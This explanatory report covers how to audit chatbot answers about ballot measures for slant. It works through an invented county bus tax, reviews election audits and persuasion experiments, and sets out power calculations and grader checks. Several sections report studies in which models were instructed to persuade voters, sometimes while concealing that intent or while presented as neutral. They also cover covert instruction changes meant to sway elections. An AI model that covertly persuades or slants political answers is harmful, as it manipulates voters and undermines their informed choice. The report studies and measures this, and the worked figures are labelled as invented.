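Both studies asked models to write something for the user. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, added requests for information, which are closer to what a voter asks. He also questioned whether templates can be neutral. One of his neutral templates inserted the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response" into a question. The phrase seems to imply that climate change requires a response, and the model appeared to react to that implication.

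Chalkidis measured the effect by comparing templates with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 had written to imitate real users. Three AI judges scored GPT-5.4 mini's answers from −2 to +2, with the two ends representing complete support for opposite positions. For neutral requests for information about climate change, the average was −1.63 with templates and −0.39 with the more natural prompts, where negative scores lean towards urgent action. On Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the lean towards Ukraine fell from 0.79 to 0.06. Across 18 combinations of topic and task, the average distance from neutral was 0.48 with templates and 0.07 with natural prompts.

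"What is the impact of the Measure K tax hike?" and "How would Measure K improve bus service?" both assume something that one side would dispute, so a model that adopts the question's framing may look more slanted than it is. Models may also recognise templates as a test. When Chalkidis asked AI models and people which prompts a real user would type, the models ranked templates last even more clearly than people did. He did not establish that recognising a test changes a model's answers.

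GPT-5.4 mini also followed the user's position most closely when asked to write something. Chalkidis regards this mainly as following instructions, which supports the objection to judging explanations by one-sided essays. When users asked for information in slanted terms, the model moved less towards their position, and on most topics it did so mainly when they already shared its lean.

Even with a well-worded question, a five-point scale can miss slant that matters for ballot measures. The IssueBench grader used "mostly pro" only for answers that overwhelmingly favoured one side. Chalkidis lowered the threshold to about 75% so that fewer one-sided answers would count as neutral. In the earlier example of 200 answers about Measure K, the average answer contained 84 words of argument, and 58 of them (69%) presented supporters' arguments. A judge who went by length would call that answer neutral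 on either scale. If most of the 200 answers were close to the average, the model's score would be near zero, even though nearly all of them leaned towards yes.

### The 2026 election audits

Several organisations audited chatbots' answers about elections before the November 2026 vote. They mostly tested whether voters would get accurate practical information.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) was the largest of these audits to publish its full set of questions. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, tested six models on questions about ten states. For each state, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as whether a voter needs identification, and five leading questions based on false or disputed claims. With web search turned on, they asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, which produced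 2,400 answers.

In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. GPT-5.5 did best in English, with 89%, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%. In about nine out of ten answers to the leading questions, the models rejected the false or misleading claims. Government websites supplied 60% of the citations for ordinary questions, but citing them more often didn't make a model more accurate. Government websites accounted for 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and 38% of Gemini's, and these were the two most accurate models.

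De la Fuente and colleagues did not score slant, and none of their questions asked what a ballot measure does. States United likewise tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on routine matters such as registration, election dates and candidates, and found the answers incomplete and inconsistent. Anthropic's April 2026 election tests checked whether Claude helped with 300 legitimate requests and declined 300 harmful ones, and Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time. A model could get a perfect score on that test even if it left the reserves out of every answer about Measure K.

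Forum AI, which evaluates AI systems, included bias in an audit that put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". Almost 36% contained at least one factual error. The 90% figure is a poor measure of slant because it counts answers with poor sources as well as biased ones. *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, a commentary on the audit, says that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT tended to present facts with a leftward tone, while Grok leaned the other way. The reported figures cover elections in general, so they don't show how the chatbots handled ballot measures.

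The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's method would still be useful for measuring slant. Before scoring the answers, its researchers listed everything a voter would need to know, including deadlines and exceptions, and checked each answer against the list. With a similar list for Measure K, a grader would notice that the answer left out the reserves, even if its tone was neutral.

One result from Utah shows why such a test needs to use the broad question a voter would ask. Utah asks voters for a four-digit identification number on mail ballots, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without one by checking the signature. When the researchers asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the number, and only four of those explained the signature check. A chatbot might likewise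 answer correctly when asked whether the bus agency has unspent reserves, but never mention them to a voter who asks what Measure K does.

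## Experiments on whether chatbot answers change votes

Chief Justice Roberts refused to judge advertisements by their effect, but researchers have run many experiments on whether chatbots persuade people. The results seem contradictory. In one experiment, a short conversation left two groups of Massachusetts residents more than 20 points apart on a ballot measure. In another, conversations about gun control and taxes had no detectable effect.

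The results conflict mostly because the researchers gave the models different instructions. Some experiments use steered conversations, in which the model is told to argue a side, while others use unsteered ones, in which it has no such instructions. Some experiments fall in between because the model favors a side or pursues an aim without disclosing it.

### Arguing for and against Question 4

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), tested steered conversations about Question 4, a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic substances and regulate them through an advisory board. About 500 people rated their position from 0 (strongly no) to 100 (strongly yes) and explained it in writing.

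Most participants then talked with a model instructed to "very effectively persuade" them to vote yes, or to vote no. The model received their written reasons and a rating of their support for legalisation, and was told to tailor its arguments to both, use easy language and preferably keep each reply under 200 words. The control groups talked with a model that tried to convince them that cats are better than dogs. This comparison controls for the experience of arguing with a chatbot, but not for learning facts about the measure.

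The researchers divided people by their initial support and gave each group a different comparison.

| Initial support | Comparison | Difference in support afterwards | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | "Vote yes" model (50 people) against cats and dogs (49) | +14.8 points | 6.0 to 23.7 |
| 20 to 80 | "Vote yes" model (95) against "vote no" model (98) | +22.7 points | 17.0 to 28.5 |
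| Above 80 | "Vote no" model (107) against cats and dogs (102) | −5.6 points | −8.9 to −2.3 |

The 22.7-point figure is the gap between two groups that the models pushed in opposite directions. If both models were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 11 points. The experiment can't confirm that, because nobody in the middle group talked about cats and dogs.

A person's attitude can shift a lot on this scale without changing their vote. According to the researchers' regression, an opponent who started at 10 would end at about 25 after talking with the "vote yes" model, compared with about 11 in the control group, and would probably still vote no. Someone who started at 50 would end at about 62 after the "vote yes" model and 39 after the "vote no" model, which could easily change their vote. A steered chatbot is therefore most likely to change the votes of people without a firm view,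 who could be much of the electorate on an obscure county tax.

The journal's referees raised a similar point about the paper's larger experiment on the 2024 presidential race. In the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee doubted that moving from 100 to 98 means much and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint. Another thought that people who agree to talk with a chatbot for several minutes may be unusually open to new arguments. Voters in a real campaign are more distracted and often more cynical.

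The models did not depend on false claims to persuade people about Question 4. Their claims had a median accuracy score of 90 out of 100, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sides, though accurate claims can still leave out the measure's risks. The cats-and-dogs model had instructions to avoid false statements, but the Question 4 models had no instructions about accuracy.

The shifts were fairly specific to psychedelics. Attitudes towards legalising psychedelics in general moved about as much as support for Question 4, while attitudes towards legalising cannabis did not move detectably in any group. A general wish to please the researchers would probably have shifted attitudes towards cannabis too.

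It is less clear how long the effect lasts. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the research, reports that about a third of the effect in the presidential experiment remained a month later. That follow-up covered only the presidential sample, so it can't show whether the effect on opinions about Question 4 faded at the same rate. Fading would matter little for voters who fill in a mail ballot while using the chatbot.

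### Why steered models persuade

David Rand, one of the paper's authors, has suggested that models persuade mainly by making factual claims. Lin and colleagues tested this idea in experiments around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They told some models to argue for a candidate as usual and others to do so without using facts or evidence.

In Canada, people who talked with a model supporting Pierre Poilievre ended 10.0 points closer to him, on a 100-point scale, than people whose model supported Mark Carney. When the models argued without facts, the gap fell to 4.2 points. In Poland, the equivalent gap fell from 9.9 points to 2.2. Removing personalised arguments in Poland cut the gap by only 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

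Missing facts may not explain the whole drop, because the messages without facts also contained fewer thought-provoking questions and did less to answer objections in advance. Still, the results fit Rand's explanation well, and they suggest that removing emotional language from a chatbot's answers would not stop them from persuading. A calm list of facts may be the most persuasive thing a model can write, particularly if the facts were chosen to suit one side.

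Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), compared many more models and methods. UK adults discussed a political issue with a model instructed to persuade them using one of eight strategies. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

Vargiu and Nai report that larger models were more persuasive across 707 issues and more than 91,000 conversations. Each tenfold increase in a model's computing power increased opinion change by about 1.6 percentage points. Training a model to persuade had a larger effect, making it up to 50% more persuasive. A setup that combined the most persuasive methods moved opinions by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed, but it was also less accurate. The models that put the most information into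 their messages were the most persuasive and made the most errors.

This trade-off complicates the evidence from Question 4, where persuasive models were mostly accurate. A company or campaign that optimised a chatbot only for persuasion might get one that makes more claims than it can support.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conversations with a single written message from the same model. Conversation was more persuasive by 2.9 points for GPT-4o (41%) and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5 (52%), which implies that the message alone moved opinions by about 7 points. That figure is more relevant to a voter who asks what Measure K does and reads only one answer. But the model wrote the message to persuade, unlike an ordinary answer.

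### When the reader doesn't know

Even when researchers instruct a model to favour one side, participants may not know about the instructions. In the presidential experiment, Lin and colleagues told participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, although it was instructed to persuade them to support Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. People can still notice when a model keeps praising one candidate, but they have fewer clues when it only leans towards one side.

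In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher and colleagues had Democrats and Republicans talk with a model that had a liberal bias, a conservative bias or neither, without telling them which. Participants formed opinions on unfamiliar political topics in one experiment and decided how to allocate a budget in the other. Their opinions and allocations moved towards the model's bias, even when it conflicted with their party.

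Because this study used unfamiliar topics, it is more relevant to local ballot measures than one about presidential candidates. Someone who has never heard of Measure K has few opinions that would help them resist a slanted answer. However, the researchers chose the models' biases, so the experiment shows what effect a deliberate slant can have but doesn't measure how slanted ordinary chatbots are.

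A model can also argue for something without revealing that it is trying to persuade. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested models instructed to get people to sign real UK petitions, including one about protecting trees, while concealing this intent. The control group discussed neutral subjects such as recycling and artificial sweeteners. As the title indicates, the models persuaded people to act. This partly answers another of the referees' complaints about the presidential experiment, that researchers should measure behaviour as well as opinions. Signing a petition still differs from voting, because it takes almost no effort and opponents cannot register their opposition on the petition.

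All these experiments gave people a political subject to discuss. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which people used a chatbot in a more ordinary way. The researchers made a single undisclosed change to the chatbot's instructions, imitating a company that secretly wanted to influence an election. The change had little effect on people's political views and was much less effective than open persuasion.

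One likely reason is that many people avoid politics when they have the choice. The researchers concluded that a company seeking larger effects would have to make its chatbot bring up political topics more often or argue more forcefully. Either change would make covert persuasion easier to detect, because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes.

This result is less reassuring for voters who ask a chatbot about a ballot measure than for people who use one for recipes and work emails. The same researchers point out that a chatbot has the most opportunity to persuade when users raise politics themselves, as they do when they ask about Measure K. An average over eight weeks of general use could be close to zero even if the few conversations about a ballot measure had a substantial effect.

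### What happens without steering

Aldahoul and colleagues compared steered and unsteered conversations directly. Their analysis covers 1,523 Americans, who each considered one proposal on gun control, one on immigration, one on police and one on taxes. For each topic, a computer randomly assigned each person to one of six conditions.

In four of the six conditions, people talked with a model that the researchers had earlier measured as relatively conservative or relatively liberal on the topic. In two of these four, the researchers gave the model a gentle instruction to argue that side. In the other two, they told the same models only to stay on topic and behave naturally. In the fifth condition, they instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to present both sides, and in the sixth there was no conversation. The conversations lasted three minutes, and people then chose whether to support or oppose the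 proposal.

Steering increased the models' persuasive effect by 10.6 percentage points. With unsteered models, people moved an estimated 0.2 points away from the model's measured position, which is well within the range of chance. The balanced conversation had no detectable effect either.

The paper reports this null result with a confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, of 0.82 to 1.17 in odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. Converted at about the same rate as the paper's other estimates, that is roughly −2 to +1.5 percentage points. The smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful converts to about 4 points. The data therefore rule out an average effect of that size, but not one of a single point.

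A null result on four familiar national topics is also weak evidence that chatbot answers won't change votes on an obscure county tax, since ballot wording seems to matter most when voters know little about a measure.

The result also calls for caution because the researchers chose the unsteered models for their stances, not for slanted explanations. Unsteered conversations ended on the side of the model's measured position 50% of the time, compared with 60% for steered ones. Chance alone would produce 50% if nearly every conversation ended on one side or the other. The unsteered models may have failed to persuade people because they didn't express their measured positions in conversation. If so, the experiment shows that stance is a poor predictor of persuasive effect, but not that slanted answers are harmless.

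The current version of the paper is also more cautious than an earlier one, whose title described models as persuasive "even in informational contexts". The researchers tested that claim on a new sample, kept separate from the data they had used to design the study, and found no detectable effect from unsteered models. The overall estimate is still positive, at 3.5 points, but the steered conversations account for it. Anyone who cites the paper as evidence that ordinary chatbot answers change opinions is relying on a claim the researchers no longer make.

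The older title matched what other researchers were finding at the time. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter and colleagues had American voters exchange five messages with a model about Joe Biden and Donald Trump, while a control group answered five political questions instead. Afterwards, those who had talked with a model leaned more towards Biden, although the models had no instructions to support him.

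The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Potter and colleagues asked about two candidates, while Aldahoul and colleagues asked about policies, and the models came from different generations. A model may produce a more lopsided conversation when it describes two candidates' records than when it describes a proposal on police funding. Participants in the older study also rated how much the conversation had influenced them. This could have encouraged them to think about influence, but the ratings can't replace a comparison with the control group's answers. The newer study is the better guide for ballot measures because it measured support for a specific proposal and separated steering from natural behaviour.

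### A chatbot built from the voter guide

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested chatbot answers about real ballot measures without steering the chatbot toward either side. They enrolled 1,463 Californians in October 2024 and assigned each to one of three propositions. Proposition 32 would have raised the minimum wage, Proposition 33 would have let local governments expand rent control, and Proposition 36 increased penalties for some drug and theft crimes. Half the participants could use BallotBot, a chatbot running on GPT-4o mini that drew its answers from the official voter guide. The others got a digital version of the guide.

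This control group is unusually good because both groups had the same source. A difference in votes would come from how the chatbot selected and presented the information, or from people finding more of it.

Participants took a quiz with the chatbot or guide open beside the questions. BallotBot made no difference on basic questions, whose answers were near the beginning of the guide. On in-depth questions, it raised the share of correct answers from about 76% to 89%. It also roughly halved how often people were highly certain of a wrong answer on these questions. BallotBot users spent longer looking up questions of their own, and more of them opened information about another proposition.

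The advantage was gone a week later, when the two groups took a similar quiz without help and scored about the same. BallotBot seems to have helped people find answers more than remember them. That may be enough for someone who looks up each measure while voting.

The quiz may also have made BallotBot look more useful than it would be to an ordinary voter. More than a third of the messages it received were quiz questions that participants had copied and pasted. It failed to find an answer about 11% of the time. A broad question such as "What does this do?" gives the chatbot more freedom to choose which facts to include, and the quiz didn't test those choices.

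After the election, participants reported how they had voted. The table gives the estimated effect of BallotBot on yes votes, with intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Measure | People in the analysis | Estimated effect on yes votes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 32 | 262 | +1.0 points | −10 to +12 |
| Proposition 33 | 218 | +8.6 points | −5 to +22 |
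| Proposition 36 | 240 | +9.0 points | −3 to +21 |

None of these effects is statistically significant, and Ash and colleagues describe them as imprecise. The results rule out only very large effects, so they don't show that BallotBot had no effect. For Propositions 33 and 36, they are compatible with BallotBot moving votes by 20 points towards yes or by a few points towards no.

All three estimates favour yes, and their precision-weighted average is 5.7 points (interval about −1 to +13). That could easily be chance. If it isn't, BallotBot may have favoured yes on all three measures by explaining what each would achieve before explaining its drawbacks. A simple left-right slant probably isn't the cause, because rent control and tougher criminal penalties tend to attract different supporters. To test this, researchers would have to score BallotBot's answers for slant and repeat the experiment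 with many more people.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from AI, studied a different question, whether chatbots leave voters better informed. Its survey of 2,499 UK adults, around the time of the 2024 general election, found that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. In AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, 2,858 people then used either a chatbot or a search engine to research political issues, including immigration, climate change and criminal justice. Belief in true claims rose and belief in false ones fell, by almost the same amount in both groups.

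This held even when the researchers told the chatbots to be more persuasive. A persuasive chatbot can evidently inform people as well as a search engine does, at least on the claims the researchers chose to test. A rise in voters' knowledge is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot's answers about a ballot measure were balanced. Voters who learn three true facts in favour of Measure K will do better on a quiz about those facts, even if the chatbot never mentioned the bus agency's unspent reserves.

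### How many people an experiment needs

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. When two equal groups are compared and support is near 50%, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ d² ≈ 3.92 ÷ d²

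Here d is the difference in support, written as a proportion. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a difference of two percentage points, d is 0.02, so each group needs 3.92 ÷ 0.0004, or about 9,800 people.

| True difference in yes votes | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 400 |
| 7 points | about 800 |
| 5 points | about 1,600 |
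| 2 points | about 9,800 |
| 1 point | about 39,000 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people. This is why small experiments find large effects or nothing, and why "nothing" often means little.

BallotBot had about 730 people in each group, but the researchers divided them among three propositions, and many did not complete the final survey or did not vote. That left only 218 to 262 people per proposition, so the experiment had 80% power only for effects of about 16 to 19 points. A slant that changed the votes of 10% of readers would probably have gone undetected. If all the participants had reported a vote on the same proposition, the experiment could have detected a difference of about 7 points.

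A small effect can change the result of a close measure. Proposition 32 failed by 49% to 51%, so about 1.3% of voters could have reversed the result by switching sides. However, a chatbot can affect only the people who ask it. If 8% of voters used one for election information, the share of adults who did so in Pew's 2026 survey, and it moved their yes vote by 7 points, the statewide yes vote would change by about half a point (0.08 × 7). That would decide only very close measures. The effect would be larger if more voters used chatbots or relied on AI summaries in search results.

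Researchers can increase statistical power without recruiting 20,000 people. Lin and colleagues measured opinions on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which removes much of the variation between people. With 193 people in the middle group, they could reliably detect a difference of about 8 points. Aldahoul and colleagues got four answers from each person by asking about four topics. However, a 100-point scale records changes that may never affect a vote, and an average over several topics may hide opposite effects on different ones.

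The most direct test of whether slant changes votes is to compare a slanted answer with an unslanted one that has the same facts, length and source. BallotBot's comparison with the voter guide comes closer to this than a comparison with a control topic such as cats and dogs. But the guide runs several pages per proposition, while BallotBot's replies averaged 96 words, so the two differed in much more than slant.

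### Whether a warning helps

A warning might help if chatbots can persuade people without their noticing. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short one on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. The warning said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

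All participants then talked with a model instructed to change their minds. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about denser housing and zoning. In the other, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions. The warning reduced the change in people's views by about 48% (confidence interval 37% to 59%), or about two points on a 100-point scale.

Some people in the Grok experiment also learned which side the model would argue, but this made no significant difference. A general warning may therefore be enough, which would help with ordinary chatbots, since nobody can say in advance which side an accidental slant will favor.

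The narrow interval understates the uncertainty in the percentage. The model usually argued against a person's initial opinion, and people with extreme initial answers tend to give more moderate ones the next time, even if nobody persuades them. The model may therefore have caused only part of the change in the unwarned group. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that the changes are not clean estimates of persuasion. The comparison between warned and unwarned people is still sound because the researchers assigned the warning at random.

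The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally, which suggests that people weren't simply rejecting everything a chatbot says. But the same warning above a fair explanation of Measure K might lead a voter to discount a correct cost estimate. These experiments can't show how often that would happen, because every model in them was steered.

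## A worked audit of one ballot measure

An experiment needs nearly 20,000 people to detect a two-point change in votes, but an audit of slant needs only a chatbot's answers and a reliable way to score them. This section illustrates such an audit with invented scores for Measure K, the half-cent sales tax for buses. The statistics and most of the checks on graders come from published work, while the three-form calculation and the use of answers deliberately slanted to different degrees are illustrations.

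### Three forms of the same tax

The audit describes the tax to the chatbot in three forms.

| Form | Does the county already collect the tax? | A yes vote | A no vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | No | Introduces the tax | Leaves the county without it |
| Repeal | Yes | Ends the tax | Leaves the tax in place |
| Keep | Yes | Leaves the tax in place | Ends the tax |

Real ballots contain similar forms. In the California Secretary of State's *Official Voter Information Guide* (2026), Proposition 40 imposes a one-time tax and Proposition 4 repeals a ban on public funding of election campaigns. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* lists a referendum in Augusta, Michigan, on whether to uphold an ordinance that rezoned land for a data centre.

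Two forms would not be enough, as a published test of moral dilemmas shows. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) asked models about a badly injured deer. In one version, a friend will euthanise the deer only if told to, and the model is asked whether to tell him. In the other, the friend will euthanise it unless stopped, and the model is asked whether to stop him. Answering "no" to both questions leaves the deer alive in one version and dead in the other, so it can't reflect a consistent view about the deer. Across 218 such pairs, the eight models answered "no" to both questions in between 6% and 55% of cases. But "no" also meant doing nothing in both versions, so the test can't separate a preference for inaction from a habit of saying "no". Asking about adopting and repealing a tax has the same problem, because "no" leaves things as they are in both forms. The keep form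 separates the two tendencies because "yes" is the answer that leaves things as they are.

Both tendencies appear in forced choices. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that four older models favoured inaction more than people did, and also leaned towards "no" when a rewording reversed what "no" meant. Llama 3.1 had both biases when trained as a chatbot and neither without that training.

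*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) also found a pull towards "no" in English questions about legal texts, but no clear pattern in German or Polish. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models lean strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no, so a researcher has to measure the tendency for each chatbot. It may also be weaker in a written explanation, where the chatbot doesn't have to pick a word.

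### Why 600 answers are worth about 109

The researcher writes 20 phrasings of the voter's question, such as "What does Measure K do?" and "can you explain measure k to me", and uses them for all three forms. Each prompt includes the same short fact sheet, changed only to fit the form. The researcher runs each of the 60 prompts 10 times, always in a new conversation, to get 600 answers.

These are not 600 independent pieces of evidence. If one phrasing happens to bring out the supporters' case, all 10 answers to it will tend to lean the same way, and an eleventh would add little. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between prompts. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula from survey statistics for the design effect,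 which is how many times larger the variance of an average becomes because of the resemblance:

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

If ρ is 0.5 and B, the number of answers per prompt, is 10, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5. The 600 answers then give about the same precision as 600 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 109 independent ones.

The 0.5 is an assumption, and a real audit would estimate ρ from its own scores. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals chatbots name, measured a correlation of 0.258. With 20 answers per prompt, even that lower correlation reduced 2,400 answers to the equivalent of 407 independent answers.

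Adding phrasings helps much more than adding repeats. Asking every Measure K prompt 20 times instead of 10 would raise the effective number from 109 to only 114, while doubling the number of phrasings would raise it to 218. Repeats are still useful for showing how often an individual voter would get a one-sided answer.

Ignoring the grouping makes results look too precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that standard errors on one reading test were three times as large after allowing for several questions about the same passage. The usual correction needs about 50 groups, according to *GYROval* (2026). With 11 to 20 groups, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. Measure K has only 20 phrasings per form, so its intervals should be somewhat wider than the standard formula gives.

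### Scoring an answer

Each answer receives a score from −1 (completely favours no) to +1 (completely favours yes). A score of zero means the answer is as balanced as a reference answer that reviewers from both campaigns approved before reading any of the chatbot's answers. The reference need not give both sides equal space. Graders compare each answer with the reference, using a checklist of facts and the counts of framing, order and hedging.

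It is safer to ask graders whether an answer favours having the tax, then have a program convert the result into a lean towards yes or no. A grader asked directly about yes or no could confuse the forms or bring in its own tendency to say yes. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) similarly relabels each yes and no on real measures as "restrict" or "allow", so that votes on differently worded questions can be compared.

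Scoring free text also avoids some problems with yes-or-no answers. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, had ten models state decisions about moral dilemmas in their own words and used other models to classify the decisions. Graders from two developers agreed on 99.3% of the decisions they both classified. But identifying a stated decision is much easier than judging whether an explanation of Measure K leans to one side.

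### Solving for the three tendencies

Let *a* be the answers' preference for the tax, *y* their preference for saying yes, and *s* their preference for the status quo. These are patterns in the text, and none of them shows which side the model would pick if forced to choose. If the three simply add together, the average scores are:

- adopt = a + y − s
- repeal = −a + y − s
- keep = a + y + s

In the adopt form, for example, *s* has a minus sign because a yes vote would change the status quo. In the repeal form, *a* also has a minus sign because a yes vote would end the tax.

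Suppose the average scores are 0.10 for adopt, −0.30 for repeal and 0.30 for keep. Adding or subtracting two equations at a time leaves a single unknown:

- adopt − repeal = 2a, so a = (0.10 + 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0.20
- keep − adopt = 2s, so s = (0.30 − 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.10
- repeal + keep = 2y, so y = (−0.30 + 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0

The answers lean towards the tax by 0.20 and towards the status quo by 0.10, and they show no lean towards voting yes in general. An audit of the adopt form alone would have found a lean of only 0.10 towards the tax, because the lean towards the status quo cancels half of the lean towards the tax in that form.

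With 109 effective answers in total, each form's 200 answers count as about 36.4. If the scores within each form have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of each form's average is 0.5 ÷ √36.4, or about 0.083. If we treat the three averages as independent, each of the three estimates has a standard error of about 0.059.

| Tendency | Estimate | 95% interval if all 600 answers were independent | 95% interval allowing for repeats |
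|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for the tax (a) | 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| Preference for saying yes (y) | 0 | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.11 |
| Preference for the status quo (s) | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.15 | −0.01 to 0.21 |

The lean towards the tax survives the correction, but the lean towards the status quo could be chance.

### When the three don't simply add

The three equations here always have a solution for the three unknowns, so finding one doesn't show that the assumption behind them is right. Suppose the answers have no general preference for the status quo, but lean towards the tax by 0.10 when it is only a proposal and by 0.30 once riders depend on the buses it pays for. The scores would again be 0.10, −0.30 and 0.30, and the calculation would still give a status quo preference of 0.10.

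Rewording Measure K cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a model that prefers the tax more once it exists would produce the same scores as one that prefers whatever exists. The researcher has to test unrelated measures. If answers about zoning and school bonds also favour leaving things alone, a general preference for the status quo becomes more plausible. Grok's and Mistral's votes against Swiss proposals from both left and right were evidence of this kind.

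A fourth form can detect a different failure, in which the preference for saying yes depends on whether the tax already exists. Suppose the county has no tax and Measure K would ban one, much as California's Proposition 42 proposed to ban new state taxes on personal property. A yes vote now means no tax and no change in what people pay, so the expected score is −a + y + s, or −0.10. A score far from that would mean the preference has this dependence. The ban doesn't exactly match the other forms, because it also restricts future governments.

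The limits of the scale can also distort the result. If *a* were 0.7 and *s* were 0.4, the keep score should be 1.1, but no answer can score above 1, so the calculation would put *s* at 0.35 or lower. Similarly, a model that is almost certain of its answer can seem unaffected by wording, which Huang handles by fitting an S-shaped curve.

Even the status quo can be hard to identify. If a tax is due to expire next year, the status quo could mean the tax voters pay now or the law that ends it. A referendum can also suspend the ordinance it challenges until the vote. According to Ballotpedia, the mayor of Mason, Michigan, expected this to happen with a data centre ordinance.

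### Checking the graders

Mirrored measures do not correct for a grader's own political bias. If a grader scores every answer 0.05 too favourably towards the tax, the error raises the adopt and keep scores and lowers the repeal score, so *a* comes out 0.05 too high. The researcher therefore needs to test the graders on texts whose slant is known.

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tried this with three planted texts, one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one balanced. AI graders from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic scored them on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The average scores were 50.1 for the left-leaning text, −62.3 for the right-leaning one and 15.5 for the balanced one. The graders clearly detected direction, but if the balanced text really was balanced, they scored it too far left. They also placed the right-leaning text more than twice as far from the balanced one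 as they placed the left-leaning text, although the right-leaning text may have been more extreme.

In an audit of Measure K, the researcher should also test how small a slant the graders can detect. The researcher starts with the reference answer and writes several versions, each more favourable to the tax than the last. One grader's results might look like this.

| Text | Average score towards the tax |
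|---|---|
| Reference answer | 0.02 |
| Warmer wording for supporters' claims | 0.18 |
| Warmer wording, plus unwarranted doubt about opponents' claims | 0.37 |
| Warmer wording, with opponents' claims removed | 0.81 |
| Reference answer without the bus agency's unspent reserves | 0.03 |

The scores rise with the planted slant in the first four rows, but the grader barely detects the omission of the reserves. The researcher should give the grader a checklist that includes the reserves and run the test again. Matching texts that favour the no side would show whether the grader is equally sensitive in both directions.

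If the improved grader still scores the reference answer at 0.02, subtracting this from *a* leaves 0.18. The interval becomes roughly 0.07 to 0.29, ignoring any uncertainty in the correction.

When a grader compares two answers, their order affects the result. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that AI graders overwhelmingly prefer the first answer they see, while *UDA* (2025) notes that some prefer the last. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) describes order effects in several model families. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and average the results. Suppose a grader puts answer A ahead by 0.3 when A comes first and by 0.1 when A comes second. A's average lead is 0.2, and order shifts it by 0.1 in either direction.

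Graders may also favour their own writing. On one set of questions, *UDA* found that models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below other graders' ratings to 90% above them. These gaps are hard to interpret because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a model may prefer its own answer when that answer really is better. A model grading slant may treat its own habits of wording as neutral.

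*Poli-Bias* (2026), which studied bias about international conflicts, is a good example of how to choose graders. It tested none of Anthropic's models, so its main grader, Claude Opus 4.5, never scored answers from its own family. GLM-4.7, from another developer, rescored every pair of answers, and its scores supported the same main conclusions. The study also hid the countries' names from the grader, which changed the scores only slightly. An audit of Measure K could likewise hide which chatbot wrote each answer.

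The three graders in Khetan and Khetan's study agreed closely and still scored the balanced text left of zero, so human readers are a necessary check. The researcher should have supporters and opponents of the tax score the same sample of answers, including some planted ones, without seeing the AI scores. If both camps say an answer favours the tax, the evidence of slant is strong. If each camp says it favours the other, the audit should report the disagreement, which averaging their scores would hide.

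### What changes an answer in use

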